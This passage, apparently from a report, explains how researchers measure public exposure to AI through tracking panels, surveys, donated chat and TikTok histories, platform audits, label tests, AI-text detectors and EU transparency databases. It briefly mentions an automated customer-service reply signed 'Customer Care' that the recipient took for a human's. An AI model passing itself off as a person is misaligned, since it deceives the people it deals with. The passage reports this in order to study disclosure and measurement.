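Pew found that 93 percent of the panel visited at least one page that mentioned AI, and 49 percent visited a page that focused on it. It also found that 58 percent ran at least one Google search that returned an AI summary, and 13 percent visited the website of an AI tool such as a chatbot.

Only the last two figures come close to measuring exposure. Counting pages that mention AI includes newspaper articles about AI that contain no AI output, and it can miss articles that a model wrote. Many of the mentions on social media were links to Meta's AI tool in Facebook's sidebar, which the visitor may never have clicked. Fifty-four percent of the panel visited a shopping page that referred to AI, but the reference could be one of Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews, which is AI output, or just the words "AI-powered" in a product description.

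The 49 percent figure has the same problem, because it counts both chatbots and news articles about them. It is also probably too high. Pew Research Center reports that, in a test on 400 labelled pages, the classifier caught 97 percent of the pages that focused on AI, but 28 percent of the pages it flagged did not focus on AI. The typical person in the 49 percent visited only three flagged pages, so some people may have been counted by mistake.

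Pew Research Center's follow-up, *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), examined the panel's 68,879 Google searches, about 77 per person, and found that 12,593 of them, or 18 percent, produced a summary. If summaries appeared at random and everyone searched equally often, practically everyone would have got at least one. Only 58 percent did, about the share expected under those assumptions if each person had made four or five searches.

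Longer searches are more likely to produce summaries, and some people search far more than others. Summaries appeared for 8 percent of searches of one or two words, compared with 53 percent of those with ten words or more. Someone who mostly uses Google to find their bank's and football club's websites could search every day without seeing one. The share of searches that produce a summary in an audit therefore can't be converted into the share of people who see one without knowing what each person searches for and how often.

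### What the panel missed

Pew's panel recorded browsing but not app use. It missed feeds such as TikTok's "For You" page, pages behind a login, and anything people did on untracked devices such as work computers. Of the five AI systems that reached Joan, a panel like this could have recorded only the summary about her ankle, and only if she searched in a tracked browser.

These gaps probably explain much of the low figure for AI tools. In March, 13 percent of the panel visited any AI tool's website, while at about the same time 34 percent of US adults told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT. Some of the 34 percent had tried ChatGPT only once, but others were using the app or a computer at work.

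*Tracking undercoverage* is the failure to track all of a person's devices and browsers. In *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) studied it with data from Spain, Portugal and Italy and treated it as a critical source of error. A University of Oxford summary suggests encouraging people to install the software on all their devices by stressing the academic purpose and benefits of the research, and using survey answers to correct for any devices left out. The commercial data behind *The Household Impact of Generative AI* record everything a household does online on a given machine, including before its first visit to a chatbot. This makes them useful for identifying when a household starts using AI, but they also miss what it does on other devices.

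Fetching pages later causes a different error, because the page may have changed or the program may get a different version. *Beyond time delays* (Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having the browsers of 412 German participants save 34,108 news articles as they appeared on screen, then fetching the same addresses with a program. About 34 percent of the content differed even with almost no delay, and waiting 90 days added only about 6.5 percentage points. Most of the error came from logins, paywalls and personalised elements, which meant the reader saw a different page from the one the program fetched.

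A newer browser extension, described in *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026), saves each page as the person sees it. More than 1,000 people in a German research panel have used it over more than two years. If a search returned an AI summary, the saved page should contain it, so researchers would not have to repeat the search. The extension works only in Chrome and Firefox, so it also misses apps.

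### Surveys about the same summaries

Pew has also asked Americans about AI search summaries in two surveys, one reported in *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* and the other by Gottfried and colleagues. This is a rare chance to compare what people say about an AI system they did not choose with a record of what they were shown.

| | Tracked panel, March 2025 | Survey, August 2025 | Survey, February 2026 |
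|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 5,153 | 5,119 |
| What counted | At least one search that returned a summary | Coming across summaries at least sometimes | Ever reading a summary |
| Search engines | Google | Any | Any |
| Yes | 58% | 65% | 60% |
| Not sure | – | 13% | 10% |

The three figures measure different things. The panel's figure covers a single month and includes summaries that people scrolled past, while the February survey has no time limit but counts only people who read them. In August, 17 percent said they came across summaries "rarely or never", so the 65 percent leaves out some people who had seen a few. The surveys also cover phones and work computers that the panel may have missed.

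Even so, the rough agreement suggests that people can often recognise AI when it is visibly labelled. In Gallup's survey, only 36 percent of people said they had used the AI-enabled products. If people noticed search summaries as rarely, about 21 percent would have reported them.

The agreement may be partly luck. Google's worldwide count of people who use summaries has grown from 1.5 billion a month in mid-2025, according to PPC Land, to 2.5 billion. If reach in the United States had risen to 80 percent by February 2026, for example, a quarter of the people shown summaries would not have reported reading them. The totals can also match when individual answers are wrong, because people who missed a summary can offset people who wrongly remember one.

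Differences between groups are even less certain. In August 2025, 62 percent of adults under 30 said they often come across summaries, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may search more, type more questions, or notice the label more often. Pew could find out by asking the tracked people the survey question and comparing each answer with that person's searches. This would also show what share of exposed people say yes, which is the number needed to correct the surveys.

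### Google's objection

Google rejected the follow-up study on the day it came out. In a statement printed in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, the company said the study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic, and that Google had not seen significant drops in total traffic to websites.

Google was mainly disputing Pew's finding about clicks. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. That gap doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. Aaron Smith of Pew told the BBC that the findings were "broadly consistent with independent studies", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*.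 This part of the dispute matters little here, because clicking doesn't affect whether people were exposed.

The complaint about skewed searches does affect the exposure figures. The panel consists of US adults who accepted tracking, and it leaves out searches in apps. Pew also counted "unique" searches. If that means it counted a repeated search only once, it gave too little weight to short searches people make every day, and the true share of searches with a summary would be below 18 percent.

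Search Engine Journal adds that Pew compared March searches with April results. Pew re-ran the searches between 7 and 17 April, one to nearly seven weeks after people made them, and the summary for a given search can change in that time. Google was expanding the feature that spring, so the later results probably contained somewhat more summaries than people had seen.

The same article quotes Duane Forrester, formerly of Microsoft's search engine Bing, objecting that Pew's sample was a tiny fraction of the nearly 500 billion searches Google handles each month. This is a weak argument, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. The main limit is that the searches came from only 900 people. The margin of error for adults under 30 is 13.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 51 people would give. Pew's finding that 20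 percent of this group visited an AI tool's site could be off by about 11 points in either direction.

None of these problems is likely to overturn the finding that a majority of US adults who browse the web saw an AI summary in March 2025, but they make 58 percent a rough and dated estimate.

### Donated histories

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and platforms comply by letting users download an archive. In *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) describe how participants donate this data by requesting their archive, choosing what to share and uploading it to the researchers. In some studies, software on the participant's device first removes names or other details. Companies do not design these archives for research, so the contents differ between platforms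 and can change from one year to the next.

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used this right to build InVivoGPT, a dataset of 300 people's ChatGPT histories. It contains about 825,000 interactions, each a prompt and its reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. That is roughly 2,750 per person, or about four a day over the average 714 days that people were active. People had an average of 461 conversations each, with a standard deviation of 531. Everyone in the dataset has at least 100 conversations, so a spread that wide means a few people have far more than the rest.

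The histories also show that people do not entirely control how much AI they are exposed to. People followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11 percent of conversations at the start of the period and in almost half by the end. This is still personal exposure, but the system may be prolonging it.

InVivoGPT can't show how many people use ChatGPT because everyone in the study already used it. The researchers recruited participants from a website for paid studies and required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes people who have used ChatGPT only a few times. Only four of the 300 participants were 65 or older. Donated data can still cover places where other records are scarce. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected complete chat histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, although these also came from paid volunteers rather than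 a representative sample.

People can also donate records of ambient exposure, which are more useful for measuring the AI they don't notice. For *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, 100 regular TikTok users donated about six months of viewing history for $15 each. They saw an average of 332 videos a day. TikTok's ranking program probably chose most of these, so the histories measure exposure that survey respondents could not have reported. They don't show whether a given video came from the ranked feed, a search or a friend's message. The researchers could not retrieve details for about a third of the 3.9 million different videos, in some cases because the videos had since disappeared.

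### Recording the whole screen

Some researchers cover apps by taking screenshots. In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026), 145 people let software on their phones take a screenshot every five seconds of use for a year, which produced 111 million images. The study reports a "daily average" of 772,709 screenshots per person, but a day has only 17,280 five-second intervals, so this must be the total per person. That is about 1,070 hours of use, or just under three hours a day.

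The study was about mental health, but screenshots like these would also be the most complete record of exposure to AI. They would include Joan's feed, the summary about her ankle and the delivery company's reply. Researchers would still have to work out which of these came from AI, because a screenshot shows only what Joan saw, and she thought a person had written the reply signed "Customer Care". Screenshots also wouldn't show the posts that a program left out of her feed.

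### Estimates from web traffic

Panels of hundreds of people are too small to compare countries month by month. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses estimates from the web-analytics company Similarweb, which combines a panel of millions of internet users with data from websites and public sources. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* divides the number of monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites by the population, counting people who visited more than one site only once. Averaged over 37 countries, this share rose from 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. In Singapore it rose from 36 to 63 percent.

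The OECD checked its figures against two other sources. It found that 27 percent of the population used chatbots in an average month at the end of 2025, compared with just under 33 percent in a survey by the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, and 30 percent in estimates by Microsoft. The agreement with Eurostat is weaker than it looks because the two measured different things. Eurostat asked people aged 16 to 74 about the past three months, and some may have counted AI search summaries. The OECD's figure is a share of the whole population, including small children. If 16-to-74-year-olds were three-quarters of the population and made up all the visitors, the OECD's 27 percent would equal 36 percent of that age group.

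Across countries, the OECD's estimates have a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's, so the two sources give broadly similar rankings of chatbot use but would often order a particular pair of countries differently. The OECD's estimates leave out people who use only the app, so AI use could appear to fall in a country where people move from the website to the app. They also leave out AI built into other products. Governments can use these estimates to follow the growth of deliberate chatbot use between surveys, but not to measure ambient exposure.

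### Who agrees, and what they do when watched

Many people who say they would share their data never do. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80 percent were willing to donate their data, but only roughly 27 percent completed the process. People who trusted researchers were more likely to finish. In a comparison of four platforms, TikTok users were the least likely to complete a donation, which could distort comparisons of exposure between platforms.

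People who donate their chat records are not always the keenest users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their chats from Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, with participants who declined. People who had used chatbots for longer and those who confided more in them were more likely to donate, but those who used them more intensely were less likely to. The researchers could correct for these differences because they had also surveyed the people who declined. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 425 of 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories agreed to share a second set of records. Their daily ChatGPT use was similar to that of the people who refused, but this comparison leaves out people who would never donate.

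Pew reports a drop from 1,254 people to 900, but that count starts with people who had already installed the tracker. Ipsos also does not invite members who needed it to supply their internet access, so the panel leaves out some of the people who are least online. As with surveys, weighting may not correct for such differences.

People may also behave differently when they know they are being recorded. A panel member can switch the tracker off, use another device, or avoid embarrassing searches. Karnam and colleagues consider donated histories better in this respect because people wrote the messages before they knew of the study. Their donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for the heaviest users of WildChat, who know that their chats will be shared. People may be more guarded when watched, but they may also use a free website differently from their own account. Donors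 can still hide things afterwards, and Cheng and colleagues, who asked for complete histories, acknowledge that participants could have left some conversations out.

Both methods also collect information about people who never agreed to take part. A donated archive can contain a friend's private messages, and a screenshot can show a colleague's medical news. Ramirez and colleagues limit this with rules for each website, applied on the participant's own device. For a bank or an email service, the extension sends only the site's name. Participants can also pause recording for 15 minutes at a time. Pew likewise did not fetch pages from email services. These protections are sensible, but they exclude some of the AI content that reaches people unannounced, such as an automated reply in Joan's inbox.

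Researchers could recover some of this by analysing the data on people's own devices. Zhao and colleagues describe a tool called Dona that processes people's chats in their own browser and sends researchers only details such as the time and length of each message. Similar software could count the AI summaries on a person's screen and send only the total. It would work for summaries because they are labelled, but would probably miss the unlabelled reply from "Customer Care".

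## Audits of feeds, search results and labels

Software that counts labelled AI content on people's screens can only be as accurate as the labels. Researchers can test the labels with an audit, for example by posting AI images themselves and checking which ones the platform marks.

Other audits collect search results or record the feed of a sock puppet account. How well their figures represent the public's exposure depends on which items the researchers collected and how many people saw each one.

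### Collecting search results

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined what TikTok and Instagram return to people who search for ordinary topics. They did the work for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, and proceeded as follows in June 2025:

1. They picked 13 hashtags, in English and in translation, on subjects such as history, health, the Pope and Donald Trump.
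2. They opened new accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany or Poland, because TikTok shows only six results to people who have not logged in.
3. They collected the results for each hashtag and saved the TikTok videos, in case the platform removed any before the analysis.
4. Two people independently judged the pictures in the top 30 results without seeing labels or descriptions. They disagreed on about 10 percent of a first sample and about 4 percent afterwards, and settled each case by discussion.
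5. They checked which of the AI items carried a label.

On TikTok, 344 of the 1,410 results (24 percent) contained AI images or video. The coders could not decide whether roughly another 4 percent did, so the share could be as high as 28 percent. Instagram returned only 13 different AI posts.

The share of AI items on TikTok with no label fell from 58 percent on 16 June to 41 percent on 26 June. Creators had applied every label except one, although TikTok says it also labels content automatically. Labels appeared on 53 percent of videos made entirely with AI, compared with 17 percent of videos that mixed AI with ordinary footage. Viewers might still have missed the disclosure on a labelled video, because TikTok accepts a hashtag as disclosure and the app can hide it until the viewer expands the description. Instagram's website showed no AI labels.

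The 24 percent is probably higher than the share for searches in general, because the researchers chose some of the subjects after AI images of them had gone viral. The AI share also varied widely. In Poland, over half of the results for one of the Pope hashtags contained AI. In Spain, the hashtag *papa* brought up many videos about fatherhood, because the word also means "dad". For the political hashtags in Poland, the AI share rose from 9 to 28 percent between the two collections.

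Of the 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten most recent posts were all AI, so a regulator looking for unlabelled AI could begin with a short list of accounts.

### Posting test content

In a search audit, the researchers have to judge which items are AI. If they post their own images, they already know.

In October 2025, the online publication Indicator tested how often platforms label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

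Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

In automatic labelling, the program that makes an image usually attaches a record of how it was made, in a format called Content Credentials, and the platform reads the record and shows a label. But Meta does not seem to attach the record to images from its meta.ai tool, and some platforms read the record without showing users a label. Indicator found that whether an image was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it.

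These tests measure the labels' sensitivity, the share of AI items that get one. They do not show how often a platform labels a real photograph as AI, which would require posting real photographs too. They are also fairly easy for platforms, because people who want to deceive can use tools that attach no record. On the other hand, the tests leave out labels that creators add themselves, which made up nearly all the labels in the TikTok search results.

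Estimating the total amount of AI content from a platform's own count requires knowing what share of it the platform labels. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. The total would be 2.6 billion if half of TikTok's AI videos carry a label, and 3.9 billion if a third do. Neither audit can show which total is closer, because neither used a representative sample of TikTok's videos.

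### Sock puppet accounts

Stanusch and colleagues avoided feeds because a feed depends on what its owner has watched. Researchers who study feeds give a sock puppet account an age and a country, then scroll through a fixed number of items.

In May 2026, Kapwing ran the simplest kind of feed audit, scrolling through the first 500 videos in the "For You" feed of one new TikTok account. Staff judged each video by hand and classed 294 of them, or 59 percent, as "AI slop". In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, the figure was 104 of 500, or 21 percent.

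Kapwing sells video-editing software, so it benefits from the publicity that a striking number about online video brings. It describes slop as careless, low-quality content, but its count includes any video with obvious AI visuals, and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-written scripts. The count therefore includes carefully made animations that are obviously AI, but misses AI videos that pass as real. Kapwing doesn't report having a second person check the judgements. It also claims in a heading that "one in three" videos is slop, which contradicts its own count.

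The greatest weakness is that TikTok had no viewing history for the account. It shows new users widely popular videos until it has data on what they like, whereas Joan's feed reflects years of scrolling. This could matter because the share of slop varies widely by topic. Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on the pages for popular hashtags and found that slop made up 57.4 percent of those in the children's category, 35 percent in science and education, and 1.3 percent in fashion. A feed split evenly between science and fashion would contain about 18 percent slop if it drew on the same videos.

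More careful designs run two accounts at the same time. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), a program ran both accounts, watching 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart. The accounts differed in only one respect. For example, one might watch videos about pets and food for longer, or appear to be in Romania instead of the United States. If the feeds differ by more than those of two identical accounts would, the researchers can attribute the difference to that factor.

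Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired accounts for a minor and an adult with the same interests. Three pairs collected 7,095 TikTok videos over ten days, and an AI model that can interpret video classified them by type of advertising. The minors' accounts got few formal adverts, and those showed no sign of targeting. They also got commercial videos that creators had not disclosed as advertising, and these closely matched the minors' interests. The study did not measure AI content, but the same design could be used to do so. It would give a government some evidence about what children see without processing real children's data.

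### Whether audits give the same answer twice

Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok and found that several results had changed. In the earlier work, following a creator influenced the feed most, but in January and February 2025, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The feeds of two identical accounts had also become less alike. The hashtags on their videos overlapped by an average of 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in one of the earlier studies.

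That low overlap weakens any audit that relies on one account. A second Kapwing account opened on the same day might have received very different videos and a different share of slop. Scrolling through 5,000 videos instead of 500 would not solve this, because they would all come from one account's feed.

It is hard to tell why the findings changed, because TikTok's ranking program, the videos on the platform and the researchers' methods had also changed. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on the replication, partly because the code from one earlier study was incomplete and the link to another's no longer worked. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. The account data they requested from TikTok lacked most of the likes and follows that their program had made through the website. TikTok's ranking program may therefore never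 have taken these into account, which could explain why following seemed to matter less.

But when they repeated some of their own tests within a short time, the results did not differ significantly. An audit can therefore describe a particular month well and still be a poor guide to the next year. A government that wanted to measure a trend would have to commission the same audit several times, with published code and several accounts of each type.

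Scripted accounts also don't behave like people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had language models operate the accounts instead. They wrote 14 personas from US census data and a Pew classification of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. Based on the persona, the model liked each post, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it. The 1,120 accounts recorded over 200,000 posts in the weeks after the US election of November 2024. X's ranked feed showed them more toxic, political and right-leaning content than its chronological feed did, and the size of the difference varied with the persona's politics.

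The study did not count AI content either, but its design is better suited to measuring exposure than a single new account is. Researchers could measure the AI share for each persona, such as Joan, a 58-year-old office worker who scrolls at breakfast, and weight each persona by how common such people are.

The main doubt is whether the model behaves as Joan would. The researchers answer that any bias in its behaviour cancels out when they compare two accounts with the same persona. That works for measuring a difference, such as the effect of showing X a different age, but not a level, such as the share of AI videos in a feed, because a level is not a comparison between accounts and so the bias remains. To check the level, researchers would need donated histories from real people who resemble the personas.

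### What research interfaces leave out

Some platforms let approved researchers search public posts directly through a research interface. These interfaces would make sock puppets unnecessary for many purposes if they contained what users see.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested whether researchers can retrieve the posts that platforms recommend through the platforms' research interfaces. They used sock puppet accounts to record more than 4,000 posts, recommended by Instagram before the 2024 US election and by TikTok before the 2025 German election. They could retrieve about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and about 50 percent of the Instagram ones through the interfaces.

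Most of the Instagram gap came from a rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Just over 49 percent of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, later lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers and then, in November 2025, to 100. Under the current rule, about 2.5 percent of the same posts would be out of reach for this reason.

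Neither interface includes livestreams or the short-lived posts called Stories. Deleted posts also disappear, even if many people have already seen them. Within weeks, between 18 and 23 percent of the TikTok posts were no longer available, and political posts disappeared more often than others. The accounts had sought out political content, so an ordinary feed would probably lose fewer posts.

For measuring AI, the most important omission from the research interfaces is a set of fields whose names suggest that the platform has checked a post for AI. Platforms send these fields to users' browsers but do not display them on the screen. Platforms do not explain the fields either, so their meaning is a guess, but a researcher with access to them might be able to count posts that a platform suspects are AI and has not labelled.

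### From the share of items to the share of viewing

None of the shares so far says how much AI people watch, because a video with ten viewers counts as much as one with ten million. To find the share of viewing, researchers can weight each item by its views:

share of viewing = Σvᵢaᵢ ÷ Σvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the number of views of item *i*, and aᵢ is 1 if the item is AI and 0 if it isn't. The top of the fraction adds up the views of the AI items and the bottom adds up all views.

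Suppose a search returns 100 videos, of which 25 are AI. Each AI video has 4,000 views and each of the other 75 has 12,000:

(25 × 4,000) ÷ (25 × 4,000 + 75 × 12,000) = 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.10

AI makes up 25 percent of the results but only 10 percent of the viewing. Its share of viewing can also be larger than its share of results. In the TikTok search results from 16 June 2025, the four most-viewed AI videos together had about 195 million views, so a few popular videos can get more views than hundreds of AI videos that hardly anyone watched.

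*Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026 by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, sampled posts in proportion to their views. Science Feedback and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on five topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. The posts came from six platforms and were in French, Polish, Slovak or Spanish. The team drew 500 posts per platform and country, and a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. The unweighted share of AI content in the sample therefore estimates its share of views.

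Professional fact-checkers then marked the posts that contained misinformation and noted which of these used AI images or video. The share that did was 24 percent on TikTok, 19 percent on YouTube, 7 percent on Facebook, less than 5 percent on X and Instagram, and zero on LinkedIn. The fact-checkers did not look for AI-written text, which may partly explain the lower figures on platforms with more text.

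These are shares of misinformation, which is a small denominator. On TikTok, misinformation was about 25 percent of the viewing that the team counted as informative, opinion or misinformation, so AI misinformation was about 6 percent of that viewing (0.25 × 0.24). This figure is probably higher than in an ordinary feed, because half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims and the topics leave out most entertainment. The figures also do not show how much AI there was in total, because the fact-checkers looked for it only in posts they had already marked as misinformation.

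Only 16.5 percent of the AI misinformation carried a visible label. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14 percent for TikTok, 1.8 percent for Facebook and 0.9 percent for YouTube. These are probably shares of all the AI misinformation in the sample, because they add up to almost exactly 16.5 percent. Science Feedback describes them as the share of each platform's AI misinformation that had a label, but the overall rate cannot be higher than the rate on every platform. YouTube's true labelling rate is therefore likely to be higher than 0.9 percent.

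Weighting by views still does not give the number of people exposed, because view counts do not separate one viewer from another and platforms decide for themselves how many seconds count as a view. Heavy users, though, are almost certainly exposed. If AI made up only 1 percent of viewing and appeared at random, someone who watched 332 videos a day, the average among the TikTok users who donated their histories, would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.99³³²) of seeing some that day. The audit's share is more useful for estimating dose. If AI made up 10 percent of viewing, the same person would see about 33 AI videos a day.

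### When software does the detecting

Large audits of text cover too many articles for people to read, so they rely on detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a model wrote a passage. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied a detector called Pangram to 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9 percent as partly or fully AI-generated. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5 percent had no disclosure of AI use from the author and 94 percent had none from the publisher.

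The 9 percent is a share of articles. The detector flagged articles in small local papers more often, and those papers presumably have fewer readers, so the flagged share of what people read could well be lower.

Detectors also make mistakes, and as in the survey example about benefits claims, false alarms matter most when true cases are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of articles are AI, and that the detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones. In 10,000 articles, it would flag:

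AI articles: 200 × 0.90 = 180

Human articles: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98

The detector flags 278 articles, or about 2.8 percent, when the true figure is 2 percent. Only 180 of those, or 65 percent, are really AI. An editor who made an accusation over every flagged article would be wrong about a third of the time.

The same detector does much better when AI is more common. If it flagged 9 percent of articles, the true share would also be about 9 percent, because the human articles it wrongly flagged would almost exactly offset the AI articles it missed. About 90 percent of the flagged articles would be AI. The newspaper figure is therefore fairly reliable overall if Pangram's error rates are close to these invented ones, but less reliable for kinds of article in which AI is rare.

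An auditor can correct the total for errors, as with a survey, but has to know the error rates precisely. In the example with 2.8 percent flagged, an auditor who believed the detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of human articles instead of 1 percent would estimate the true share at only 0.9 percent. Researchers can measure this false-flag rate by running the detector on articles published before language models existed, though human writing may have changed since then.

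Human coders also make errors, and two trained coders can agree because both mistake the same AI video for a real one. As AI video improves, coders will probably miss more of it, so a series of hand-coded audits could show AI video levelling off while it was still spreading.

### What European law now gives auditors

In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data, and the AI Act requires labels.

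Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to let researchers who study risks to society use publicly accessible data. Another part of the article lets researchers apply through a national regulator for non-public data. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a report on a September 2026 conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) says about 25 services are designated and calls the access helpful but "not a perfect solution". ChatGPT's duties under the Act's strictest tier begin this month, so researchers should be able to start asking OpenAI for data.

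Platforms have been slow to cooperate. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, and only LinkedIn supplied it. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their research interfaces, and the team had to use search functions and outside tools for the rest. Bekavac and Mayer report that the Commission has fined X €120 million in a case that covered its failure to give researchers enough access, and has reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta on the same duty. The Act doesn't define "publicly accessible", which leaves platforms some room to decide what researchers can see.

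Even if Joan lived in the EU, Article 40 would not help with most of what reached her. It covers her feed and search results, but not the delivery company's replies or the software that scored her application, because neither company runs a very large platform.

Article 50 of the AI Act covers some of the rest. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Companies that provide AI systems must mark their output so that software can detect it, and must make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The reply signed "Customer Care" would probably break that rule. Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes, which Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, describes as content that looks authentic but is not. The Commission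 has published guidelines on when a label is necessary, and Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, warns designers that the sparkle icon many products use for AI features isn't enough.

The start date varies. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported on 2 December 2026 that companies had to mark AI output from that day. The December date probably applies to systems already on the market in August, which would include most of the tools people now use.

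Auditors should also expect gaps in the law to affect their results. As Stanusch and colleagues point out, Article 50 does not bind platforms that only distribute content. The Digital Services Act asks the largest platforms to reduce the risks from deceptive AI images, and lists prominent markings as one way to do it. News text is also mostly exempt, because publishers don't have to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A European newspaper could therefore publish undisclosed articles like those Pangram flagged in America without breaking the rule.

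Audits are well suited to checking whether companies obey these rules, because a regulator needs to know only what the system did, not how many people saw it. Indicator ran both of its labelling tests before Article 50 applied, so they can serve as a baseline. If Indicator repeats them with the same tools and platforms in 2027, the results will show roughly how much labelling has improved, but not how much of the improvement is due to the law. Feeds will improve more slowly than the test results, because ranking programs can still recommend unlabelled videos posted before August.

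## Moderation and automated decisions about people

An audit detects AI from what a system displays, but some systems remove content or make decisions out of sight. During Joan's day, these were the filter that deleted her comment and the software that scored her job application.

Moderation and automated decisions about people are the hardest cases of ambient exposure to measure. A survey could ask a job applicant whether she got the job, and a tracking app could save the rejection email, but neither would detect the program behind the decision. The evidence has to come from the institutions that run the systems, and some governments now require them to publish it. The EU has a record of individual moderation decisions, but most public records on hiring, credit, insurance, welfare and triage only list systems.

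### One record for each restriction

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post has to send its author a "statement of reasons". *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain, including the facts behind the decision, the rule the post broke, and whether the platform used automated means. If Joan lived in the EU, she would find out whether a program had helped to delete her comment, but the people who would have read it would get no notice.

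Platforms also have to file a copy in the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission runs and anyone can search. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the form. Two compulsory fields concern automation:

- *automated detection*, which is "yes" if software found the post and "no" if it didn't
- *automated decision*, which is "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated".

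The platform also gives the date of the post, the date of the decision, the type of content, and the type of restriction, which can be removal, demotion or a label. The record leaves out the post itself and anything that identifies its author. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the daily files stay online for 18 months, so researchers who want a longer series have to keep their own copies.

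The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the 180 days to early September 2026, and 43 percent of them recorded fully automated decisions. That is about 21 million restrictions a day, 9 million of them fully automated.

Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* finds that Google Shopping files most of the statements, almost all about product listings, so this total mostly doesn't reflect what people say online. Google Shopping's exact share is uncertain because Maynard's estimate of the total volume is about three times what the Commission's counter implies, but the eight largest social media platforms filed only 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

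### Platforms fill in the form differently

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares those 630 million statements with the summary reports that the same platforms must publish. The two should describe the same decisions, but they often disagree on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but did not mark a single statement as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99 percent of its statements as partially automated, but its summary reported a very high level of full automation. X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated, which the researchers consider implausible because X made almost all of these decisions on the day the post went up.

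These choices largely determine the automated share. TikTok marked 91 percent of its 169 million statements as fully automated, and these make up 24 percent of the eight platforms' total. If every statement from Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest were also counted as fully automated, the automated share would be about 89 percent. The researchers suggest that the Commission define the three options more precisely, since platforms seem to interpret them differently.

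The two sources also disagree about how many decisions there were. For restrictions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules, in the second half of 2025, they give:

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
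| YouTube (without adverts) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Someone who used only the database would conclude that X and YouTube barely moderate what users post.

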